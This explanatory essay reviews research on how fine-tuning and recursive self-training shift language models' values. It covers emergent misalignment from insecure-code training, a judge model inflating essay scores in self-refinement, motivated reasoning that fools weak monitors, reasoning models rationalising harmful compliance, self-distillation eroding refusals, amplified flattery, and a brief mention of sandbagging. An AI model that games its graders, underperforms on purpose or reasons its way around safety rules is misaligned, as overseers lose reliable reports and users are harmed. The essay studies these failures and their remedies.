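Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single fine-tuning step can fail to preserve alignment. They fine-tuned well-behaved models on examples in which the assistant supplies code with security holes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational.

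The educational control shows that the insecure code is not a sufficient cause. An assistant that gives insecure code to someone who asked for working software is doing something different from a teacher who shows a class what a vulnerability looks like, and the models apparently generalised from that difference. By analogy, training on a batch of letters containing invented phone calls with tenants might teach a model something about lying as well as about writing letters.

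Betley and colleagues' result does not strictly refute the second premise of the induction, because that premise starts from an aligned teacher and their data did not come from one. The result does bear on how accurate the teacher has to be, since training on a fault in one subject produced faults in many. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue further, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, that misalignment confined to one subject is harder to produce than misalignment that spreads. If they are right, a developer can't count on an error staying within the subject where it started.

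A competent programmer who read the training examples would have found the security holes. She would probably then have predicted that the model would write bad code, and tested for that.

### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Both of those experiments planted a trait on purpose. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined what ordinary post-training does to a model's values when nobody is trying to change them.

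They measured values through stances. From a collection of questions that people in 75 countries had put to chatbots, they drew 550 that call for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, spread evenly over 11 topics. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value on a topic is the average of those three probabilities over all its answers. If v(t) is the average for one stance at point t in training, then

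drift magnitude = v(end of stage) − v(start of stage)

On a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's classification 92% of the time.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on one of two popular data sets, WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI's older chatbots, or Alpaca, which is synthetic. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Most of the change with WildChat happened in the first 9% of training steps. The two data sets had different effects because about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. People chose these data sets to teach models to follow instructions, and the changes in stance were a side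 effect.

Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference optimisation on two standard data sets with three algorithms: DPO; PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that penalises moving away from the starting model; and SimPO, which drops the starting model from the calculation. They call the resulting drift minimal. That is fair for abortion and immigration in most runs, but SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both larger than the shift Alpaca caused on immigration.

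To find out why most of the effects were small, they examined the preference data and found that the better and worse answers in a pair usually differed in style and length, but hardly at all in stance. So they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When the pairs favoured supportive answers on immigration, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO barely changed it. When the pairs favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposing immigration, because it works against what fine-tuning has already made likely.

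Gemini models show a similar pattern. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and warns against extending the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

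These findings suggest that most of the risk in a self-training loop comes from the step where the model learns by imitation. In STaR and the first stage of Constitutional AI, the student will probably learn the stances in the answers it imitates along with the skill. If the previous version of the same model wrote those answers, the student already has their stances, so one round should change it little. In the WildChat result, by contrast, the student picked up the neutrality of another company's chatbot.

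Self-rewarding training uses DPO, so its effect on values depends on the differences between the judge's highest- and lowest-scored drafts. Draft B offered the tenant a plan and draft C threatened eviction, so they differ in values as well as tone. DPO limits how far the model moves from its starting point within a round, but the next round starts from the changed model.

Stances on public questions are only a small part of what Christiano meant by alignment. A model could become more neutral on immigration without becoming less honest with its user, or become less honest without changing its stance. Still, Bhatia and colleagues' experiment is one of the few to show an ordinary training step moving something recognisable as a value in a particular direction, for a reason visible in the data. A reviewer could have found the 72% by counting, but if she had read the conversations one at a time,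 she would have seen a cautious assistant and no reason to object.

### Revising with a judge that shares one's mistakes

Amplification changes no weights, but it could still indirectly change what a model values. It can produce answers that serve the overseer worse, and distillation then trains the model on those answers.

The clearest early example is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. One copy of a model marked a college application essay out of ten against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote the essay. The two copies repeated this five times for each of 23 human-written essays. Three human markers, using the same rubric, scored every version without seeing the others.

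With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's did not. The judge and the human raters kept agreeing only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human raters found that the text stopped improving after the first rewrite or got worse.

A third copy of GPT-3.5, which read each essay without the history of the exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The model could therefore mark essays, but the conversation that the judge shared with the author skewed its scores. When judge and author had seen the same number of earlier drafts, the gap between machine and human scores was clear, and it was wider when both had seen three drafts instead of one. When one had seen more drafts than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge and an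 author built from one model tend to make the same mistakes, and that a shared history pushes both towards the same mistake.

This is a small case of amplification adding misaligned optimisation, which violates Cotra's conditions, and it happened without ill intent in any copy. An easy remedy is to use a grader that sees only the finished letter, as in self-rewarding training, which avoids the shared history but not the shared weights. The repeated critique and revision in Constitutional AI looks more like the experiment, and Bai and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first revision. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later drafts rose, which is some reason to expect the problem to shrink in stronger models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

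In this case, the human markers noticed the decline because they scored the drafts independently. Someone who read only the judge's comments would have thought the essay was steadily improving.

### Longer thinking after training has changed the aim

Most current models reason at length before they answer, which is the most common form of amplification. If a model's values have shifted a little, more reasoning might correct the shift, particularly if the model can refer to written principles. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested this in a severe case.

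Researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer a certain kind of answer. In one case they rewarded complying with harmful requests. In the others they rewarded choosing the risky or the safe option in a gamble, or taking a smaller payment now or a larger one later. The method resembles self-rewarding training with an outside judge. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, the best and worst became training examples, and the process ran ten times. The researchers then gave the trained model a short constitution that called for the opposite behaviour and asked it to reason through the principles before answering.

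As training went on, the models followed the constitution less in all five cases, and their reasoning became more strained. They reinterpreted principles or played down harms until the answer they had learned to give seemed to fit. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of arguing towards a conclusion already chosen. They used a larger model to rate how motivated each piece of reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of them checked 50 of these ratings by hand, and 46 were within one point of the human rating.

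Part of the effect may come from the set-up. In the gambling and payment tasks, the researchers asked the model for its own view of the right answer before it went through the principles, which encourages it to justify that view afterward. When they told the model only to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. Because they trained the model against the constitution on purpose, the experiment can't show that ordinary training produces a conflict with it.

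It does show that extra reasoning can't be relied on to fix the problem once the conflict exists. Christiano's basin of attraction argument relied on the model to help correct its own faults. A model with this conflict would read the housing association's rules, reason about them at length and conclude that they permit the over-generous letter. In a loop, a grader with the same tendency would then accept the argument. Howe and Carroll found that a small monitoring model sometimes approved an answer after reading the reasoning, even though it had flagged the same answer when shown it without the reasoning. A stronger monitor was seldom misled.

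*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports a related problem that arose without any hostile training. It studied open reasoning models that their developers had trained on mathematics, science or code, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The original models refused almost all plainly harmful requests, but the reasoning models complied with most of them, though they still classified the requests as harmful when asked. In many cases, their reasoning justified complying by assuming an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned.

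This is stronger evidence against the idea of an alignment-preserving step than the planted faults are, because the data were harmless and the aim was only to teach skill. Yong and Bach searched one model's open training data, about 1,000 worked problems, for the phrases that typically accompanied these rationalisations and found none. A reader would have approved every example. Adding as few as 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety restored refusals to over 95% and kept the gains in reasoning, but someone had to know that those examples were needed.

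### Steps that improved behaviour

Self-training can also repair this kind of damage. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 models and smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. Before each harmful request, the researchers added a sentence telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. The model then wrote out its reasoning and a refusal, and it answered harmless requests as usual. A separate safety classifier discarded unsafe answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rest, with the added sentence removed.

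The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate of harmful answers on one standard test fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. In six of the seven models, the method gave a better average safety score than any of the alternatives trained for comparison, several of which used answers from a larger model. Training on another model family's answers could weaken reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it learned from safety data written by a similar-sized DeepSeek-derived model.

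Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer a model's own answers. Let p be the distribution of answers the model gives to a request, a the share of them that the classifier accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of its accepted answers alone. For any other distribution r that contains only acceptable answers,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log a + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the minimum change needed to meet the classifier's standard. If the classifier accepts 60% of the answers, this term is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. The second term is zero only if r is the distribution of the model's own accepted answers, so that distribution satisfies the classifier with the smallest change. This is a reason to let the model write its own data when a step should alter one behaviour and leave the others alone. The added instruction to refuse changes the distribution somewhat, and Lee and colleagues can bound that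 distortion but not exclude it.

Filtering without the instruction did not reduce safety errors. The researchers had the model answer each request five times and kept the request only if all five answers were safe. A request the model handles safely nine times in ten passes this test 59% of the time, while one it handles safely half the time passes 3% of the time. The filter therefore mostly keeps requests the model already handles safely. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average safety error rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3% with filtering alone, but fell to 4.5% with the instruction.

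This success relied on the instruction and the classifier, both of which came from outside the loop. The instruction depends on knowing which requests are harmful. The same classifier family also scored the harmfulness tests, so the results partly show that the model learned that classifier's standard. The method also assumes that earlier training left the model with some knowledge of safety. The results show that one round can move a model towards its overseer's values if the overseer has already specified them.

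*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of self-distillation in which the hint is the user's next message instead of an expert's example. If the housing officer responds to a draft by saying that the tenant can't work overtime, training makes the model less likely to write "overtime", but the model learns almost nothing if she changes the subject.

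They trained four models on 14,000 real conversations that contained signs of approval or complaint. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B won 51.9% of comparisons on a general helpfulness test, up from 49.3%, and improved slightly on instruction-following, knowledge and writing. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on helpfulness but had the clearest loss, 1.2 points on hard coding and mathematics questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chatbot answers in the same conversations halved Qwen3-4B's helpfulness score, so the distillation method mattered a lot.

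These tests measure quality, and Kleine Buening and colleagues did not report how the models' values changed. Another of their experiments suggests how easily a model's manner can change. They trained Qwen3-4B on simulated users who liked short, casual answers, then switched after 250 exchanges to users who wanted the opposite, and the model soon reversed its style. This is good if the person giving feedback is the rightful overseer, but the researchers warn that users may reward evasive or misleading answers and that the method cannot distinguish benign signals from hostile ones. For example, if an officer thanks the model for a letter that promises too much, the model learns to overpromise.

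### What reading the data can catch

The optimistic comment on Huang and colleagues' paper in 2022 was that anyone could read a model's generated training data and see where the next step would lead. The single-step experiments support this only for faults that a reader can see in the text and whose consequences are predictable from it, such as openly harmful answers. A reader would have found nothing revealing in the numbers from the wolf experiment, and the mathematics problems that weakened refusals were sound.

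*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that filtering undesirable examples out of the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning and that other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. It offers seven hypotheses for why filtering falls short. Subliminal learning could let a trait survive even when every example that displays it is removed, although Nief and colleagues' results suggest that this requires rather particular conditions.

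Examining the model itself may reveal more than examining the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and found biases strong enough for simple tools to identify the subject. This is close to the inspection that Hubinger wanted after every change of teacher. However, the method works on narrow training. A self-training round usually mixes thousands of unrelated requests, so a slight general shift might leave a much fainter trace.

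Bhatia and colleagues used a simpler method: they asked every saved version of a model the same 550 questions. This would work in any loop whose developer keeps the intermediate versions, and it doesn't require a theory of how a change arose. But it detects changes only on the topics the questions cover, and developers may not know which topics to include. The models that Yong and Bach studied were trained for mathematics, so their developers had little reason to expect a change in how the models answered requests for help with a crime.

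## What happens to a model's traits over many rounds?

Two 2026 studies tracked models over many rounds of self-training, and their results seem to conflict. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues found that traits usually hold steady or fade. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang started with two models that refused harmful requests and ended with models that complied with nearly all of them.

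### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues asked whether self-training strengthens a tendency that a model already has or is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. They gave each model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of example answers. The traits were "bliss" (a mystical, gushing tone), superstitious optimism, flattery, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of reckless advice. One flattering example praises a user for deciding to replace all their books with rocks.

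The model then answered open-ended requests for advice, the next model trained on those answers, and the process repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, once for the strength of the trait and once for coherence. If s(M) is the trait score of model M, a run counted as amplification when

max over rounds j ≥ 4 of [s(M_j) − s(M_seed)] ≥ 15

where M_seed is the model that first received the trait. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scoring. The definition can't register growth in a model that starts above 85.

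The researchers compared three kinds of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. In the second, models learned from free-form documents written by their predecessors, which imitates how AI-written web pages end up in later models' training text. The third was DPO, the preference method used in self-rewarding training. In the first two, every round restarted from the original model, so only the data carried over, except when the researchers were testing the effect of continuing from the previous round's model.

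With supervised fine-tuning, most traits held steady or faded. Superstitious optimism grew in one configuration starting from 24 example answers, but with 26 examples it had almost vanished by the sixth round. Larger samples made the copying more faithful without strengthening the trait. When each model trained on 250 or 1,000 answers from its predecessor, bliss stayed roughly constant, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 rounds.

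Document training gave similar results. Of 270 runs covering three of the traits, 12 showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, each model had trained on only 30 documents. When each trained on 50, the trait held steady or faded. Chance probably explains part of this, since a sample of 30 documents can easily express a trait more strongly than the model usually does.

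### How often the growth recurs

The researchers then reran supervised fine-tuning configurations in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. When they kept the model that had first received the trait and redid only the later rounds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained that first model, the trait grew in only one of 170.

The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because a retrained first model often lacked the trait altogether, leaving the loop nothing to amplify. Small changes in training could determine whether a trait took hold. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 example answers raised the first model's trait score from about 5 to about 40. A developer whose model has already picked up a tendency is closer to the first case, but 43 in 170 overstates the risk because the researchers repeated only configurations that had already gone wrong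 once. Hopelessness also accounts for 36 of the 43, so the rate for the other traits was 7 in 110.

Most amplified models broke down as the trait grew. The superstitious model eventually answered in strings of emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues call this tradeoff a natural deterrent, because nobody would release such a model. Flattery is an important exception. The flattering models fell into stock phrases of praise but stayed fluent, and they congratulated users on stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. A user who wants encouragement might rate those answers highly.

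### A preference for the newest answers

DPO gave a different result when each round started from the previous round's weights. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected answer from the original one. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent a company that keeps updating a model for users who like its recent manner better than its old one.

Superstitious optimism and bliss now grew reliably, and became extreme in some runs. Contempt for humanity grew moderately and misalignment only slightly. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, but in one run the researchers examined closely, the sentences had become very short by the fourth round. Traits also grew when the losing answers came from the model from two rounds earlier, which is closer to how a company would collect comparisons.

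Restarting each round from the original model removed most of this growth. Scores rose in only one restarted configuration, which used a constant learning rate and a large data set, and they stopped rising after the second round.

An invented example shows why restarting could matter. Suppose that 10% of a model's letters promise tenants too much, and that one round of preference training adds 0.4 to the log-odds of such a letter. If the weights carry over, ten rounds add 4, and the share reaches 86%. If every round restarts from the original weights, each new model gets the increase only once, and the share stays near 14% however many rounds there are.

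Carrying the weights over is not enough to make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues also ran document training without restarting and found no significant amplification. In supervised fine-tuning, hopelessness behaved much the same whether or not they restarted. Their results for the four combinations follow.

| What training rewards | Each round restarts from the original model | Weights carry over |
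|---|---|---|
| Imitating the last model's output | Traits mostly hold or fade | Much the same |
| Preferring the last model's answers to older ones | Little or no growth | Reliable growth for two traits, less for two others |

The bottom right cell is uncomfortably close to some real designs. Self-rewarding training carries its weights over from round to round and uses DPO. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* is closer still, because it takes the losing answers from the initial model to keep the training signal strong. But in Roe and colleagues' experiment the newest answer always won, whereas in self-rewarding training a judge picks the winner from several drafts. A trait should therefore grow this way only if the judge tends to favour it, as it apparently favoured length.

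Roe and colleagues advise companies that keep updating their models to track undesirable traits that are likely to please graders, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. They also mention sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests of ability), because training that rewards cautious answers could reinforce it.

A mild case of a trait spreading through training has already occurred in OpenAI's public models, which began to use goblins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, during which the company unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses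 but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the reward.

OpenAI's account shows that a small reward in one part of training can have a visible effect several models later. This was not a controlled experiment, because a company changes many things between models, and the account can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of whatever carried over. No failing test led OpenAI to the cause, and the company writes that the problem crept in subtly. People noticed because goblins are conspicuous, and a similar increase in flattery would probably have taken longer to spot.

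### What restarting leaves behind

Researchers also restart every round for a reason unrelated to safety. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) does so for ten generations to separate damage to the data from changes in the weights. This makes the results easier to interpret but excludes the condition in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow.

Starting each round from the original model doesn't remove a trait that is already in the data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B, with the number lists used in research on subliminal learning. Only the first model read anything about owls. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the first model's filtered lists, then wrote the lists for the next copy.

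The researchers tested each generation with 20 requests to choose an animal. The first model mentioned owls in every answer, the next in 55.6% of answers on average, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. In the toy recursion, λ was about 0.86 per round in the early generations and 0.93 in the later ones, so the preference faded more slowly over time. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem also suggests that a trait should fade when every learner starts with the same prior, but ten generations are too few to tell whether this one would disappear or level off.

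Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original's, along the direction in which the owl-loving teachers had moved. The tenth generation still had about 58% of its teacher's displacement. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers, but the internal measure was still positive for every request. The researchers then added the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original to the original's activity as it wrote. With the system prompt still removed, the original now mentioned owls in about 19% of answers.

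A developer who tested only the tenth model's behaviour, under the wrong prompt, would have concluded that the trait was gone. The internal measure would have been little help, because Vo and colleagues needed the first teachers to build it, and a developer looking for an unknown trait has no such teacher. The experiment is also narrow, following one harmless preference through three chains. The researchers picked two of these chains because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers. In another chain, the first model answered mostly in words, so the filter left very little to train on and the preference did not pass on.

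### Refusals that wear away

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the trait and then watched what happened to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead applied self-distillation recursively without planting a trait. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with a hint in its input, and here each updated model became the next teacher.

The main experiments used two open 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The training set contained 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. The hint was the same short, harmless remark every time and had no bearing on whether the model should comply. In one version of the method, the student wrote the training answers. In the other, the teacher wrote them after seeing the hint.

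The researchers then measured how often the models complied with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests. When the teacher wrote the training answers, Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% before training to as much as 97% afterwards, and Phi-4's rose from 26% to 94%. When the student wrote them, compliance rose less, reaching between 47% and 73% in most cases. A second safety test also showed large increases. Scores on grade-school mathematics and on following instructions did not fall, so a developer who tested only ability would not have noticed the problem.

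The figures are peaks, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded models that gave nonsensical answers more than 5% of the time, then reported the stage of training with the highest harmfulness scores on a set of validation questions. With more training, the models degenerated and began repeating the hint. The result therefore shows how bad such a loop can get, and a developer who stopped at an arbitrary point might see much less harmful behavior. But Qwen3 needed only six passes through the 20 requests, or 120 small updates, to reach its reported stage.

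As a control, the researchers used a hint that told the model to decline, and compliance stayed about the same or fell. This fits the single-round result of Lee and colleagues, whose instruction to refuse made models safer. The method can apparently strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on the hint.

In a more realistic version, the hint came from a simulated user, played by a smaller model told to be friendly, accept refusals and never press for an answer. Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. In the version where the user reacted to a finished answer, it was told to give only positive feedback, so it praised refusals at first but would also have praised unsafe answers once the model began to give them. Real users would presumably object at least sometimes, though Kleine Buening and colleagues had already warned that users may reward bad answers.

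The effect grew with model size. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest became less compliant, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64 percentage points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to their input, so the same hint gives a stronger training signal. Smaller models also complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise.

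Training could raise compliance without harmful requests in the training set. Harmless requests chosen at random had no such effect in the researchers' preliminary tests, but when the researchers selected harmless requests for their expected effect, compliance rose to between 53% and 83%. The questions and answers in that training data would have looked ordinary to a person reading them.

### How a harmless hint could do this

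Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared each updated model with the original, word by word, and found that the difference grew during training and was concentrated at the start of the answer. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly changes the first few words a model writes. A model that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, but it may help if it opens differently. The researchers tentatively suggest that the hint slightly changes the probabilities of those opening words, training makes the change permanent, and the next teacher then adds the same hint to the already changed model.

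This is harder to accept in its simple form because the original models complied no more often, and sometimes less often, when the hints were added to their input without any training, so the teacher was at first at least as safe as the student. If the hint was pushing the model towards compliance, it changed only the probabilities of words the model hardly ever chose, which didn't show in its behaviour. A developer who checked the hint in advance would therefore have approved it.

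### Why the two results differ

Both experiments are consistent with the explanation that a trait grows when the weights carry over from round to round and something in the training pushes in the same direction every time. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, the push came from always preferring the newest answers, and in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' it came from the repeated hint. Ordinary imitation has no consistent push, and restarting prevents successive pushes from adding up. The fixed judge in Ferbach's theorem gives the same kind of push.

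Neither paper tests this hypothesis across both set-ups. Roe and colleagues didn't use self-distillation, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues never restarted the student from its original weights between rounds. In one test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and compliance didn't rise, but the student's weights still carried over. This suggests that changing the teacher between rounds matters, but leaves open what restarting the student would do.

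Misalignment grew only slightly under DPO, which fits the hypothesis poorly because the weights carried over between rounds and the push was as consistent as it was for bliss. The kind of behaviour may matter as much as the kind of loop. A small change could remove a refusal if it depends on a few opening words, whereas a persona has to last through a whole answer.

Another possibility is that loops wear away whatever post-training added most recently. The traits that Roe and colleagues implanted tended to fade, and so did the refusals that developers had trained into Qwen3 and Phi-4. But this doesn't explain why bliss grew under DPO, or why the refusals survived when the teacher stayed fixed.

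A direct test would run recursive self-distillation twice, once carrying the weights over between rounds and once restarting each round, and measure refusals and an implanted trait in both runs. For future work, Vo and colleagues propose part of this test, rerunning their owl experiment without restarts and with continual preference optimisation.

These results may also not hold for larger models or more varied training data. Roe and colleagues used models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they ran their DPO experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model. The largest model Abdel Sadek and colleagues used had 32 billion. Kimi K3, from which Cognition built SWE-2, is far larger. Roe and colleagues also trained on at most a few thousand short, single-exchange examples per round. A company's post-training mixes many kinds of data, and some of it could counteract an effect that looks overwhelming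 in a small experiment.

### Which remedies worked

Several of the tests above double as tests of remedies. The compliance figures in the table are for the 440 unsafe requests.

| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restart every round from the original model | Roe and colleagues | Traits mostly stopped growing |
| Keep the original model as the teacher | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Compliance did not rise |
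| Fine-tune on the original teacher's safe answers | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Compliance fell slightly |
| Replace some harmful requests with random harmless ones | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Compliance rose in 11 of 12 runs |
| Train only on harmless requests that a filter rated least risky | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Compliance fell in Qwen3 and rose in Phi-4 |

Mixing in harmless requests didn't protect the models. A developer would probably try this remedy first, since most real training sets are already mixed. With 15 harmless requests among the 20, compliance still reached 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4 when the teacher wrote the answers. Compliance fell in only one run, to 14%, for Qwen3 with the same mixture and student-written answers. With five harmless requests, Phi-4 reached 99%, compared with 94% for harmful requests alone.

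With the filter, Qwen3's compliance fell from 31% to 28% or 23%, depending on who wrote the training answers, but Phi-4's rose from 26% to 55% or 47%. The requests in that test were harmless, and the filter had rated them the safest available. These results are hard to reconcile with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' claim that random harmless requests have no effect, for which they cite a preliminary exploration without giving figures. The claim may hold for only one of the two models.

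The remedies that worked all tie the loop to the original model, which has drawbacks. If the teacher never changes, nothing the student learns carries over to the next round, so the process is no longer recursive self-improvement. Restarting from the original weights each round is less drastic because improvements can still pass through the data, as they do in STaR. But Roe and colleagues measured traits and coherence, not how much skill a restarted loop gains compared with one that keeps its weights. A company would also be reluctant to discard the weights from a reinforcement-learning run that took months.

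Roe and colleagues suggest, as compromises, either limiting the number of preference rounds that build directly on one another or alternating those rounds with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, curated data set. The second idea is meant to address a weakness in DPO, which limits how far a model moves within a round but not over the whole loop. They did not test the alternating scheme.

### Measuring from the first model

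The same problem affects monitoring. Suppose each round moves a model 0.02 units in the same direction. An alarm that sounds only when a single round moves the model by more than 0.05 will never sound. If the developer instead measures the total change from the first model and sets the limit at 0.44, the alarm sounds in round 23.

*SAHOO* uses this second approach, with 0.44 as its limit. Its Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the first one on four measures and combines them using weights that its author fitted to a small set of examples labelled by people:

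drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The first term measures how far apart the two answers are in a model's internal representation of meaning. The second compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread, the third compares features such as length and the use of lists, and the last compares word frequencies. The process stops if the index goes over the limit, quality stops improving, or an answer breaks all the rules set for it.

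The framework ran on Qwen3-8B with 189 tasks, for up to 20 cycles each. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The index rose early, levelled off after three to five cycles and on average stayed below the limit. All rule violations were in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

These results provide little evidence about drift in a model's weights. *SAHOO* describes each cycle as producing an improved model, but the procedure builds a new prompt from feedback on the last answer and applies it, and the paper describes no retraining. The loop is therefore closer to Pan and colleagues' repeatedly revised essays than to self-distillation. *SAHOO* also has no comparison run without the safeguards, so it is unclear whether they kept drift low or it would have stayed low anyway. The paper also reports inconsistent convergence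 rates, 27.5% of tasks in one place and 91.5% in another. The count it gives both times, 173 of 189, matches the higher figure.

Comparing each model with the first is still a sound idea, and it works for loops that do retrain. Roe and colleagues scored every model against the one that first received the trait, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared each version's word probabilities with the original's. Choosing what to measure is harder. If the housing officer's model starts offering repayments of £25 a month instead of £75, the letter's meaning, length and vocabulary barely change, so an index like *SAHOO*'s would hardly move. The index would move much more if the model kept the £75 offer but put it into bullet points. A trait score like Roe and colleagues' could detect the first change and be unaffected by the second, but only if someone had thought to test for overgenerous terms.

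The first model also has to be a suitable standard. *SAHOO* acknowledges that if the starting model is already misaligned, the index measures distance from the wrong baseline. Restarting from the original model has the same problem, because every round brings back that model's faults along with its good behaviour.
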